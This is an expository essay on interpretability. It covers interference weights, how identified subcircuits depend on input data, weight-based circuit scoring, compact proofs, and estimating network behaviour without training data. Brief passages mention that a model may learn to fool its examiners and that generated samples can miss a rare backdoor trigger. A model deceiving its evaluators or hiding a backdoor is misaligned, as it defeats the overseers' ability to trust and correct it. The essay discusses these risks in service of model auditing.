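The weight of −0.5 from piano to tree exists only because three directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane, but someone reading the weights could conclude that the network treats pianos as evidence against trees. The weight survives training because pictures with both a tree and a piano are rare. Olah and colleagues define an interference weight as a by-product of superposition that makes the network's performance worse, or at least doesn't improve it, so rarity isn't part of the definition.

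Their first toy model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and learns to reproduce its input. Each feature is active in 2 per cent of inputs, so a given pair is active together in only 0.04 per cent. Multiplying out the weights gives 10,000 connections between features, but the task needs only the 100 that connect each feature to itself.

Two proposed methods measure how much of a weight is real. One compares it with an ideal weight, roughly the one the network would have if it had room to represent each feature separately, and counts the difference as interference. The other deletes the weight and measures how much the network's error rises. Both depend on the data, because the ideal weights and the error are only defined for some distribution of inputs. For example, a weight of −0.5 from a piano feature to a tree feature could be interference on one set of pictures and real on another.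 If the network often mistook green wallpaper for trees, a piano would be useful evidence that the scene was indoors, and deleting the weight would increase the error.

Ignoring small weights, the obvious approach without data, would fail in a second toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, because the real and interference weights there overlap in size. Olah and colleagues had seen the same overlap in a small language model. When they trained a second copy of their first toy model from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. This comparison is a useful test, but it requires training another network on the same kind of data, which someone with only a downloaded set of weights can't do.

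In another variant, the features came in two groups of 100, and no input contained features from both. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative, probably because no training input tested these connections. An analyst who assumed that the largest weights were the most meaningful would therefore focus mostly on connections that didn't matter during training.

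Leaving out interference weights makes an explanation shorter but less global, since these weights still affect the network's behaviour on unusual inputs. They may help to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced, and they present all their results as very preliminary.

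### Rare words and common words

If the connections included in an explanation depend partly on data, different data might lead to different explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the inputs but not the task. A model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. An induction head can do this whichever words appear.

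The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They used ACDC, the method that deletes connections one at a time, to find subcircuits for each condition. Three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models produced 75 subcircuits. To compare two subcircuits, they divided the number of connections the two shared by the number found in at least one of them.

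| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The last column concerns connections that appeared in only one of the five conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these to the core connections common to all five and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the connections came from and by 0.733 on the others, so connections that seemed to be a special mechanism for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

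Most of the structural variation was unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, two searches on the same frequency band with different example words shared only 39 per cent of their connections, hardly more than searches on different bands did. Of the connections specific to one condition, only about 1 per cent appeared in all three searches. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions made up at least 99 per cent of the gap between the common core and the full subcircuits. Swapping activations between bands in these models made the output follow the source at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as swapping within a band.

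Finding the same function everywhere could mean that the method is insensitive, so it was also tested on small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms. These networks learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. The overlap between the two subcircuits was only 0.21, and connections specific to one did not help with the other, so the method can detect a real difference.

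Transfer between bands was sometimes incomplete. In the largest model, subcircuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on the two more common bands, but subcircuits from the more common bands reached only 72 per cent on the rarer ones. The subcircuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the gap. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, connections specific to one band again transferred well, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

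These results are encouraging for someone who lacks the training data, because the exact mix of words made little difference to the mechanism. But varying word frequency changes the input only mildly. Every condition still contained a repeated sequence, so the researchers had to know which behaviour they were looking for. Random words with no repetition would have left nothing to copy and no error for ACDC to measure.

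### Seven tasks and one answer

Scoring connections only by the size of their weights does not require specifying which behaviour to explain. This can work when the network has a single purpose. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Each point repeatedly updates its values using those of its neighbours. The method scores every connection, takes the highest-scoring ones and extends each into a complete path from input to output. The score can measure how a connection affects the output when the input changes, or it can be the size of the weight.

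In a network trained to find shortest distances, scoring by weight size picked out 10 of 18,240 connections, exactly the subcircuit that earlier theoretical work had predicted. These 10 connections alone did the task as well as the whole network, and deleting them raised the error from 0.06 to about 21,900. The result depends on the training method, which penalised large weights and so pushed the unnecessary ones towards zero, leaving little besides the algorithm to find.

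They then trained one network on seven tasks, such as finding shortest paths and finding lines whose removal would split the graph. Its shared layers had 99,712 connections. Scoring by weight size necessarily returned the same subcircuit for all seven tasks, because a weight has the same size whatever the task. The scores based on inputs produced a different subcircuit for each task, with more overlap between related tasks. For most tasks, these subcircuits explained the network's behaviour better than the one chosen by weight size.

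A more careful structural method could probably separate the tasks to some extent. Each task had its own input and output weights, but He and colleagues searched only the shared layers. Another method could start from one task's output weights and trace backwards. The failure is therefore specific to this score, although any replacement would still require knowing which outputs go with which task.

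Another of their networks shows what reading the weights can add. It computed both the shortest distance to each point and whether one could reach the point at all. A subcircuit of 11 connections did both, and its weights gave a simple formula for the second answer:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal distance

The network reused the distance to decide whether a point was reachable, treating anything very far away as unreachable, instead of learning a separate check. The score becomes negative when the internal distance exceeds about 9.04, so if the formula holds for long routes, the network would wrongly reject a point reachable only by a long enough route. The network classified every point in the 300 test graphs correctly, so the tests didn't expose this error. Olah's preference for global accounts makes most sense in cases like this, where someone can use the weights to predict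 an error that doesn't show up on the available inputs.

### Substitutes for the training distribution

Someone who has the weights but not the data can replace the training distribution with something else. Each substitute involves a different assumption:

| Substitute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Every possible input | Any combination of input values might occur |
| Independent random values | Inputs have no structure that matters for the question |
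| Text written by the model itself | The model writes the kind of text it will have to read |
| Inputs reconstructed from the weights | The weights contain a fair record of the data |

A compact proof guarantees a network's performance over all inputs with a calculation much shorter than testing them one by one. Suppose a unit fires when its sum is above zero. The trunk and foliage units together add 3 to the sum, and 100 other binary inputs can lower it by at most 2 in total. One subtraction (3 − 2 = 1) then proves that the unit fires for all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the other inputs.

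Such proofs are sensitive to interference. If 10,000 unwanted inputs each contribute either 0.01 or −0.01, they lower the sum by 100 in the worst case. If their signs are random, they typically change it by only about 1 (0.01 × √10,000). A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can rule that case out, so it may guarantee nothing about a network that works well in practice. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues needed such a detailed description of their networks for the five-card group to get useful guarantees.

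Even a guarantee over all inputs doesn't remove the input distribution completely. Wu and colleagues, for example, guarantee 95 per cent accuracy when all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements are equally likely. The network could still be wrong on up to 720 of those pairs, and a user who asked only about the pairs it gets wrong would never get a right answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate a network's average output by reasoning from its weights, at least as accurately as running it on random samples would in the same time. The general version of the problem assumes the inputs are uniformly random bits, and the work on particular networks mostly assumes inputs drawn independently from a bell curve.

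ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the known structure gives no reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, but someone would have to supply it.

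For a single rectified linear unit, the calculation is exact. If every input value x is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's sum has mean b and standard deviation ‖w‖, the size of its weights. Its average activation is therefore

b Φ(b/‖w‖) + ‖w‖ φ(b/‖w‖)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of that point. For the edge detector with 8 in the centre and −1 around it, ‖w‖ = √72 and b = 0, so the average is about 3.4.

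Deeper networks are harder because the outputs of one layer are correlated when they reach the next. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method that tracks averages, variances, covariances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer. ARC reported that this method competes with sampling for networks with random weights. It had also made substantial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer, but it left other input distributions for later.

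Reasoning about a model's weights cannot reveal what people will ask it. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center says that one has to measure how often they ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice. He considers this acceptable because training has optimised the model to look good, and it may have learned to fool its examiners, whereas nobody has optimised people's questions to mislead examiners. He would therefore learn about the inputs from samples but analyse the model through its structure.

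His simplest example assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation and an unknown average. One estimates the average from the samples, then calculates the model's behaviour from the fitted curve. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true average is 0, and the model fails whenever an input exceeds 3, which happens 0.135 per cent of the time. Estimating this rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 74,000 samples by counting failures, but about 1,100 by fitting the curve. Fitting needs fewer samples only because it assumes the curve's shape, so if extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve implies, the fitted estimate will be too low however many samples one collects.

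A language model can generate text for its own analysis, which then needs no outside data. This is most likely to work for a model trained only to predict ordinary text, since its output should roughly resemble that text. A chatbot that has learned to write answers may generate text that doesn't resemble the questions people ask. Generated text can also miss rare inputs. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 100,000 generated texts, a collection of 10,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing it. An image classifier can't generate its own inputs this way because it doesn't produce images.

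For a classifier, one can use images reconstructed from the weights, such as Yin and colleagues' picture of a volcano. This is somewhat circular, because the method favours whatever the network already responds to. A part that helps recognise volcanoes will probably be active in these images even if it is rarely active in real photographs. Reconstructed images are therefore better for finding out what a part can do than for judging how often it matters.

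### The tree detector on white noise

Jenner's example also applies to the first two substitutes. If every possible image is equally likely, the inputs are white noise. Bell-curve inputs are also white noise, but with a different spread of brightness. These distributions are the easiest to calculate with, but a tree detector seems least meaningful on them.

In the formula for a single unit, the average activation on noise depends only on the size of the weights and the constant b. Shuffling the edge detector's weights would therefore leave its average at 3.4. The average would also stay the same if one shuffled the weights of a unit that form a picture of a tree, so it cannot distinguish that unit from a meaningless one with the same b and weights of the same size.

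But noise can still reveal the picture if one keeps a record of the images as well as the activations. Multiply each noise image by the activation it produces, then average the results. For bell-curve noise, the outcome is

average of (activation × image) = Φ(b/‖w‖) × w

With b = 0, the average image is exactly half the unit's weights, so it shows the tree. Neuroscientists use a similar technique to find what cells in the visual system respond to. Noise can work well as a probe, even though we learn very little from it about when the unit is useful.

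The technique becomes impractical for a more selective detector. Suppose a unit responds only to images whose cosine with a template of 10,000 pixels is at least 0.5. The probability that a noise image does so is below 10⁻⁶²⁰, so the unit would never respond in any feasible number of trials. Someone who watched only its activations could not tell it from a unit with no connections. But its weights would be the same as before, and one could still work out from them that it would respond to a tree.

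How a network uses a tree detector depends on its inputs. On photographs, Bau and colleagues' scene classifier became much worse at recognising ski resorts when its tree unit and three others were switched off. If a unit never responds to noise, switching it off changes nothing on noise inputs. The deletion test for interference weights would therefore count every connection in the detector as unnecessary on noise, even though the same connections are real on photographs.

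Jenner can therefore call the part a tree detector without knowing what inputs the network now receives, provided that the name describes what the part would do if shown a tree. He can't infer from the weights that the detector currently does anything for the network, and it probably doesn't if the network receives only white noise.
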